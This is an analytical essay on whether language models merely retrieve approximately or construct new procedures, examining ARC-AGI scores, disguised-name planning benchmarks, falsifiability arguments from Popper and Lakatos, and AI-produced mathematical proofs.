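In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet summed up how language models work as "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that such a system can reach any level of skill at any task, given the right training data, but can't adapt to a new kind of task because it has no program for that task and no way to build one.

Chollet had designed a test for this ability in 2019, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. As *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes, each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and then turn that one upside down. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the answer for a new grid.

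Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising on some of them shouldn't supply the programs for the others. Solving them requires only ideas that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count, and no language or specialist knowledge. Two people who tried the private set of the original puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024, even though language models had grown enormously in between. Brute-force enumeration had scored up to 50% years earlier. Chollet's account predicts this, but low scores alone can't confirm it, because a model that misreads a grid presented as rows of digits will fail however good it is at building programs.

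### The o3 result

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had not published these puzzles.

Chollet changed his view. He wrote that adapting to a new task takes both a stock of reusable functions and the ability to combine them into a new program. Earlier language models, he said, had only the functions, while o3 had both. He called this a breakthrough that fixed "the inability to recombine knowledge at test time". Results on the disguised block-stacking problems also support this view, since o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, solved about half of them and GPT-4o solved none.

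He was less sure how o3 did it. He guessed that the model searches through many possible chains of thought, each of them a program written in ordinary language, while a second model judges which are promising. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) quotes another researcher, Nathan Lambert, who thought o3 might be a single language model writing text in the usual way. On either account, program retrieval is a poor description of o3 if the model puts together a procedure it didn't already have. But we can't assume that the written chain of thought is that procedure, because models sometimes reach right answers after invalid steps.

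One objection was cost. At the prices ARC Prize later used, o3 cost $26 a puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024 attempts, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Mitchell wrote that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She later preferred to call the method heuristic search, because the model's attempts weren't random.

The expense is a good reason to doubt that o3 was as efficient as a person, but it is weak evidence that o3 was retrieving. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid, so a thousand blind guesses would be useless. As Mitchell understood the procedure, OpenAI also took the model's most common answer, so producing the right answer only occasionally would not have been enough.

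The objection about training is more serious. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The hidden puzzles follow other rules, so o3 couldn't simply reuse whole programs from the public ones. But it might have learned the steps from which the puzzle-writers tend to build their rules, which would make the hidden puzzles less novel than they look. (The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, so the result doesn't carry over to it automatically.)

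Mitchell also asked whether o3 could use the same ideas outside the puzzles. She gives the example of a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but played much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to link particular patterns of pixels to particular actions, without any general concept of a paddle. A high score on new puzzles in a familiar format can't rule out a similar weakness, though o3 had coped with a change of rule, which is a much bigger change than moving a paddle.

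### Solvers with almost nothing to retrieve

By January 2026, Chollet and his co-authors credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems they hadn't prepared for. But they argued that this ability still depended on knowledge. A model could reliably take on a kind of task only if its training text covered the subject well and its answers could be checked. They added that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast seems too strong, because Anderson's students were poor at transferring their skill from reading LISP code to writing it.

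Their report also describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights and hardly any knowledge to draw on. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, without any text, to find the shortest description of the grids. It still solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI set.

Program retrieval can't explain this, because there was no stored program to fetch. The network's designers built some useful structure into it, but not the rule for each puzzle. Under the compilation reply, CompressARC is still retrieving, because it compiled its procedure from data. But the data are the examples in the question. By that standard, anyone who works out a puzzle's rule from its examples is retrieving the rule, so calling something retrieval no longer tells us whether it used memory.

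Other systems have a language model write the new procedure as computer code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one from the company Poetiq, which has a model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and fixes errors. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025. Critics objected that the method is specific to ARC-AGI, and Poetiq answered that the solver is specialised but the system behind it is not. Because people can read code, a developer can check for retrieval by searching the training data for a program that solves the puzzle, which is much easier than looking for a vector program in billions of weights.

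### Games without instructions

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. It has to do this in few moves, because the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game.

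The best frontier model scored 0.51% at launch. Later results depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets a model keep notes. The provider adapter, another type of harness, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
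| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. This is close to what Chollet had said language models couldn't do. Fetching a program for a similar game might give a model a start, but Astra had to learn each new game's rules by playing it.

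Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the adapter, the software around Astra. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to compare companies' models, but the adapter doesn't contain the rules of the games. It preserves what the model has worked out, and a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would do badly too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

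Some harnesses supply more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's mechanism as a runnable program, check its predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, and two Claude models together reached 99%. The weights didn't change. Schema's engineers deserve some of the credit because they supplied the method of forming and testing theories, but the model still had to write a program for a game whose rules nobody had given it. The program also had to predict the game correctly, so it is better evidence of a working procedure than a chain of thought that comes before a right answer.

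Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He questions how widely Astra can build new procedures, whereas on the program retrieval view a model cannot build them at all.

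The puzzles are nearly solved as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. The system ran offline (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so it couldn't have looked anything up on the internet.

Chollet has moved further from his 2023 account. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said in September that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence. His organisation, ARC Prize, defines this as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It now plans a fourth test, ARC-AGI-4, to target what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying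 known ideas and creating new ones. So the limit it tests for has moved from building new programs to having new ideas.

### Familiar steps in a new order

One could still say that these systems only combine steps they already had. Whether that is a kind of retrieval is easier to judge with a small puzzle. Suppose a solver knows three operations on lists of numbers, which are to drop the first number, to reverse the list and to double every number. The puzzle gives two examples:

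3, 1, 2 → 4, 2

5, 4, 7, 1 → 2, 14, 8

The rule is to drop the first number, reverse the list, then double each number. The first list becomes [1, 2], then [2, 1], and finally [4, 2]. Given the new list [6, 9, 2, 5], the solver should answer [10, 4, 18]. If the solver reverses before dropping, the first example comes out as [2, 6] instead of [4, 2].

Both attempts use the same three stored operations, but they give different answers because the order differs. So the solver has to retrieve the operations and also get their order from the examples. If it had already learned "drop, reverse, double" as a single routine, we could say that it selected the routine. Otherwise, it has combined stored operations into a procedure that wasn't itself stored.

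A model may well have stored a common sequence of operations as one piece, so a convincing test needs sequences too numerous to have all appeared in training. With twenty operations, there are 3.2 million sequences of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten. A model that reliably works out or follows random ten-step sequences can't have seen them all in training.

Following a given sequence of operations is easier than finding one. If the user writes "drop the first number, reverse the list, then double everything", the model only has to select each operation and pass its result to the next, though it may never have run that combination before. ARC-AGI tasks are harder because they provide only examples, and the solver must find the sequence.

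The model may have fetched a program for finding sequences, as a defender might argue, perhaps one that tries combinations until something fits. But a stored program that writes new programs is what Chollet originally said models lacked. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents such a program, AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It starts with basic pattern-matchers and uses an evolutionary search to find the combination that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Only the search procedure and the pattern-matchers were stored in advance, and AlexNot assembled its programs for the puzzles during the search.

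Being able only to combine known steps is also not much of a limitation unless the steps are large. Every computer program is a sequence of instructions from a fixed and fairly short list. A formal proof applies a small set of logical rules repeatedly, as would a fully formal version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal reports Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Saying that a model "only recombines" means it can't stray far from its training data if the pieces are whole paragraphs or ready-made solutions, but it rules out almost nothing if they are as small as "reverse the list". The designers of ARC-AGI-4 will face the same difficulty when they try to distinguish a new idea from a new arrangement of old ones.

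## Can the approximate retrieval view be shown wrong?

A claim that rules out almost nothing is hard to test. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out something people could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, which astronomers could check during the eclipse of 1919.

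Popper later contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. According to Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into a river needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. The theory could explain whatever anyone did, which Popper considered a fault.

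Popper's standard is harder to apply than it sounds, because a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all our beliefs in 1951. If T is the theory, A the other assumptions needed to derive a prediction, and P the prediction, then

(T and A) → P

When a prediction turns out false, we can conclude only that the theory or one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's laws. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from their calculations, they searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist and the error was in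 Newton's theory.

In 1970, Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may protect a theory in this way, but he asked whether the repair predicts anything new. Astronomers could use the repair for Uranus to work out where to point their telescopes. Lakatos called a research programme degenerating if its defenders keep making repairs that only explain away the latest awkward result.

### Four claims under one name

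People use "retrieval" for at least four claims about language models, and the claims differ enormously in how much they forbid.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Models recall answers | Correct answers that the model can't have stored |
| Models interpolate between near cases | Correct answers where the near cases are missing or would mislead |
| Models run stored procedures but build none | A working procedure for a task whose rule the model had to discover |
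| Whatever models do derives from their training data | Nothing that a trained model could do |

The claim that models only recall is already refuted, since no model has room for a table of forty-digit sums. Interpolation is harder to test, because researchers have to define in advance which cases count as near and then leave them out of the training data. Chollet held roughly that models build no procedures, but he gave up that view after o3's results on ARC-AGI.

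The claim about derivation is different. Suppose a model takes a test of 600 problems. That everything it does derives from its training data is compatible with a score of 0, a score of 600 and every score in between. It's equally compatible with finding a lookup table inside the model, or a circuit that adds. A result E supports a claim H over its denial only if

P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

and this H doesn't make any of those results more likely than another. Domingos's theorem doesn't help, because it holds for lookup tables and rule-learning networks alike. Strictly speaking, the claim does forbid a network with random weights from solving planning problems before any training, but nobody in this dispute expects one to.

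None of this makes the claim false, and it's probably true in a loose sense. But if someone argues for recall whenever a model fails and falls back on derivation whenever it succeeds, no result can count against their position.

Kambhampati says that models "most of the time" probably don't learn the algorithm, so finding a single circuit that implements one wouldn't refute his claim. Researchers could test it by picking, say, forty skills before looking inside a model, then checking how many depend on reusable computation. If thirty did, "most of the time" would be wrong for that model and that list of skills.

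### Renaming the blocks

In 2024, Kambhampati also proposed a test that could count against his view. It disguises the names in planning problems to make approximate retrieval less effective. In Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known disguise, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "block A is on block B" becomes "A craves B". The rules stay the same, but a model that finds its plans by recalling text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

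In results that Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only 1 of 600 disguised ones. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, solved 376 ordinary problems and 5 disguised ones. These clear results fit the retrieval view well. But the later reasoning models o1-preview and R1 solved roughly half of the disguised problems.

Those problems came from PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most sixteen steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since extended to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. For the disguised versions, they replaced all the names with random strings. The models had no tools, and a validation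 program checked every plan.

| Solver | Problems | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names | Disguised as share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small | 210 | 1 | 0.5% |
| o1-preview | 600 small | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 600 small | 582 | 256 | 44% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 360 hard | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 hard | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 hard | 233 | 203 | 87% |
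| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 hard | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 360 hard | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Scorpion Maidu had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the ordinary tasks and came within three tasks of it on the disguised ones. On Blocksworld alone, R1 solved 19 ordinary tasks but only 3 disguised ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 34 to 31. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39, so differences of a few tasks are probably noise.

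If the collapse in GPT-4's performance when the names were disguised was evidence for retrieval, the small effect of the same change on Gemini must be evidence against it. A defender can still question the test's assumptions, as Duhem would have expected. One is that disguising the names hides everything a model might recognise, but Corrêa and colleagues found that it doesn't. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile or Transport from the structure alone, so it could have drawn on material about them in its training data.

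But it never identified the other four domains, and there it did just as well. Adding up the scores by domain, Gemini went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. It lost seven tasks in each group. (Models don't write down everything they compute, so Gemini may have recognised more than it mentioned. Even so, a defender who relies on this needs some evidence of it.)

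Defenders of the retrieval view could also attribute newer models' results to training on disguised problems. Developers may well have done such training, since Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years. But random strings are new every time, so this training could only teach a model to plan without relying on the names, which is the ability Kambhampati was testing for.

Other results from this period vary a lot. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised, and scored nearly the same on each set. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely. In *EvoPlan* (2026), models that planned directly scored 0% on two disguised versions of Blocksworld. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed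 the terms of Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced.

A defender of the approximate retrieval view can say that many language models still depend heavily on familiar words, but can no longer say that all language models fail without them.

The test has a weakness in the other direction too, because people also fail it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), most students could work out which cards to turn over to check a rule about beer and drinking age, but hardly any could when the same kind of rule was about letters and numbers. This doesn't show that the students had memorised the answer about beer. A drop in performance after renaming shows that a solver uses the meanings of words, but not whether it uses them to recall a plan or to work one out. Still, GPT-4's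 score fell to one problem in 600, which suggests that it has little ability to work out plans.

### A verdict left open

Kambhampati and colleagues called the results on the disguised problems arguably more impressive than those on the ordinary ones. They asked whether reasoning models depend so little on the content of their original training text that they have moved "beyond approximate retrieval". They wrote that "the jury is still out", though there was some evidence that the models had been trained heavily on the benchmarks and that small changes to a prompt could worsen their performance.

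That was reasonable to write in 2025, and it treats the view as something evidence could overturn. It also offers a usable standard, which is how much a model's success depends on familiar content. When every name was replaced with gibberish, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 6% of the tasks it had solved before. By that standard, the result is strong evidence against retrieval in this model.

The next part of the same paper, however, describes post-training as compiling reasoning into retrieval. If that description covers any success that post-training brings, no test score could show the approximate retrieval view wrong. Gemini's success on 231 disguised tasks would count as compiled retrieval, and so would a perfect score.

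Lakatos asked whether an idea predicts anything new, and Kambhampati's version of the compiling idea does. He and his colleagues argue that a model trained on problems of a certain size quickly stops making good guesses at larger sizes, so post-training has to proceed in stages, each teaching the model to handle somewhat longer problems. In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models have an "inference horizon", a limit to how far they can follow steps, which newer models have extended unevenly. His version would be wrong if a model trained on short problems could solve much longer ones equally well.

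The evidence on this prediction is mixed, since success often fades quickly beyond the training size, but not always. Llama-2 became much less accurate at base-9 sums as they got longer, as Kambhampati would expect. But the network that Wu and colleagues trained to follow variables could handle chains three times as long as any in its training.

For commercial models, outsiders can't run the test properly, because they don't know what sizes the training covered. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts. Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and building the goal from there, a method that works for any number of blocks. These are impressive lengths for anyone who thinks models recall plans, but a company might have trained its model on plans just as long. (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*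 (2026) credits the models with solving problems of up to 477 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues mention that number only as the size of the largest task they set.)

The general compilation reply doesn't even predict that success will fade as problems get larger, because an algorithm that works at every size would also have come from data. Kambhampati's narrower account does predict this, which makes it the better theory, even though it is the one that experiments can count against.

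### Learning longer sums from its own answers

One experiment seems to test the prediction about size directly, but both sides can describe it in their own terms. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers of up to ten digits. They then had it answer slightly longer sums, added its answers to the training data and trained it again. They repeated this with longer and longer sums until the network could add numbers of a hundred digits, with no sign that it had reached a limit.

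People who think that networks learn rules can point out that nobody gave the network a correct answer to any sum longer than ten digits. It trained on its own answers to eleven-digit sums, so it had to get them right to learn from them, and there are far too many such sums for it to have stored the answers. If it had guessed badly, its mistakes would have accumulated from one round of training to the next.

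Kambhampati and colleagues cite the same experiment as consistent with their account. They would qualify the term "self-improvement", and prefer to say that the model was "incrementally compiling the verifier signal". The network's need for repeated rounds of training supports this. If it had fully learned column addition from the ten-digit sums, it could have gone straight to a hundred digits. Instead, as they predict, it could reliably add numbers only a little longer than those it had practised on.

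The verifier part of their description fits less well. Lee and colleagues had no program checking the sums. For the easiest tasks, including addition with the digits written in reverse order, they kept the network's answers without filtering them. For harder tasks they discarded suspiciously short answers, or kept those on which several networks agreed. Agreement between networks is a kind of signal, but where there was no filter, it's hard to see what signal there was to compile. The researchers did contribute the order of the problems, from short to long.

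Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides can accept that the network computes sums it never stored, that its range grew in small steps, and that it learned from text it had written itself. The result refutes the claim that the network only recalls stored sums. It does not refute the claim about derivation, because the network's own answers had become training data. A more useful experiment would stop training at, for example, 50 digits and measure how accuracy falls at 51, 60 and 100. If the network's reach beyond its training grew from round to round, the network would be getting closer to a general rule. If it never got more than a digit or two beyond its latest practice, Kambhampati's description would be the better one.

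### Proofs that nobody had written

Training text can't contain a solution to a problem that no human has solved. Epoch AI, a research group, has built a benchmark from 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026. The models work offline with a collection of mathematics papers. The test will lose its value as people publish solutions, but a model whose training data ends before August 2026 can't retrieve a solution from that data.

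The results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are a far more dramatic case. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable can take one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the links. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints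 can hold at once from those in which only a tiny fraction can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. The proof relies on a code, a way of writing information redundantly so that spot checks reveal errors. Specialists already had two standard ones, the long code and the short code, but the model used neither. Moshkovitz described the model's recursive construction as "completely new" and "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and earlier results invoked without explanation. The proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, but Aaronson noted that apparently no human had yet understood it.

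The next month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson titled his post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to add a note explaining that he was being ironic. "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 phrase for programs that string together words they have seen.

These proofs refute the claim that models only recall answers. They also count heavily against interpolation in any simple sense, because blending two valid proofs doesn't normally give a valid proof of something else. A defender's better option is the one Kambhampati set out in 2024, that models generate guesses and something else has to check them. A checker can make a poor guesser look very good. If each guess has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N guesses is right is

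1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, a thousand guesses will include a correct one 63% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) shows that guessing and checking works in practice. Its best system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic version, which alternated between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

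The reply explains why models that are often wrong can still produce correct mathematics, but not where the good guesses come from. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a checker that only approves finished proofs can't help find the right one. Lean can also check steps one at a time, but it accepts any valid step, including one that leads nowhere. The steps that lead towards the theorem still have to be picked out, and in these systems the language model mostly does this.

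OpenAI's results leave even less room for trial and error. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average. A sixty-page proof takes something like 50,000 tokens, so even 20 million would be enough for only about 400 complete drafts. Only 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate, so for the rest, Lean probably hadn't verified the whole proof before the model finished.

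A defender of the approximate retrieval view could answer that the checking happened during post-training and has become part of the guessing. But a system that can guess a correct sixty-page argument within a few hundred tries is doing most of what people mean by finding a proof. Calling its output a guess may be a fair reminder that it comes without a guarantee, but it no longer explains much about how the model produced it.

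The defender's strongest evidence is that some AI proofs seem to combine techniques that already existed. The blogger vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, argues that this is true of the unit distance result of May 2026, and that only the combination was new. Leech and colleagues quote a similar verdict on one of the October results, which showed that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The paper on that result presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians often publish papers like that, so this doesn't distinguish models from people. But a defender could reasonably predict from it that AI proofs will rarely contain new techniques. The Unique Games proof, as Moshkovitz describes it, is already one exception.

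Researchers also can't tell from a proof how much of it came from remembered techniques and how much from new construction. To find out, they would need the kind of evidence about a model's internal workings that they have for clock arithmetic.

Kambhampati has another explanation for the success in mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof is either correct or not, so both provide convenient training signals. On his account, a model can learn what the steps look like and combine them into something for a checker to verify, without learning any general way to reason. If so, models that improve at proofs should improve much less at reasoning that no program can check. Similar improvement in that kind of reasoning, on problems unlike any they had trained on, would be evidence against his explanation.

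### Is the rival view any easier to refute?

Those who think that models learn procedures can also explain away any failure, by saying that the model had learned the procedure but made a mistake in carrying it out. People do make such mistakes, and so do models, as Llama did when following an addition program. But if every error is explained this way, the claim that a model has learned a procedure rules out no more than the claim that everything derives from data.

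The excuse can be made to predict something. If a model makes each step correctly with probability p, and its slips are independent, it will complete n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. Take the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. For a solver that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly, we get:

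| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Apple's 2025 study *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses completely once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi get hard enough. But a solver with a correct method and a small, constant error rate per move would also go from usually succeeding to almost always failing when five discs are added. A collapse therefore isn't enough to show that a model lacks the procedure.

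But researchers can use the same numbers to refute the excuse, by estimating the slip rate from short problems and predicting the results on long ones. If a model solves 77% of the puzzles with eight discs and none with nine, a constant slip rate can't be the reason. A sudden drop just past the largest size in the training data would point towards Kambhampati's account instead. Slips should also be scattered and change when the model tries again, while a missing rule should cause the same mistake each time, as in Llama's trouble with sums in which both numbers began with 4.

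Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has offered a different explanation for the Apple results. He told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. This is a respectable repair by Lakatos's standard, because anyone with access to GPT-5.5 can test it by running the puzzles again. If the newer models' accuracy collapsed at the same puzzle sizes, he would have to withdraw the explanation.

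Some failures can't plausibly be explained as slips in carrying out a general procedure. Suppose each planning problem took ten steps. GPT-4 would have needed to get about 90% of its steps right to solve 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names, but only about 53% to solve 1 of 600 with the disguised names. Someone who insists that GPT-4 had a general planning procedure has to say that its rate of slips rose from about 10% to 47% because the words changed. Slips that depend this much on wording amount to the dependence on familiar words that Kambhampati said GPT-4 had.
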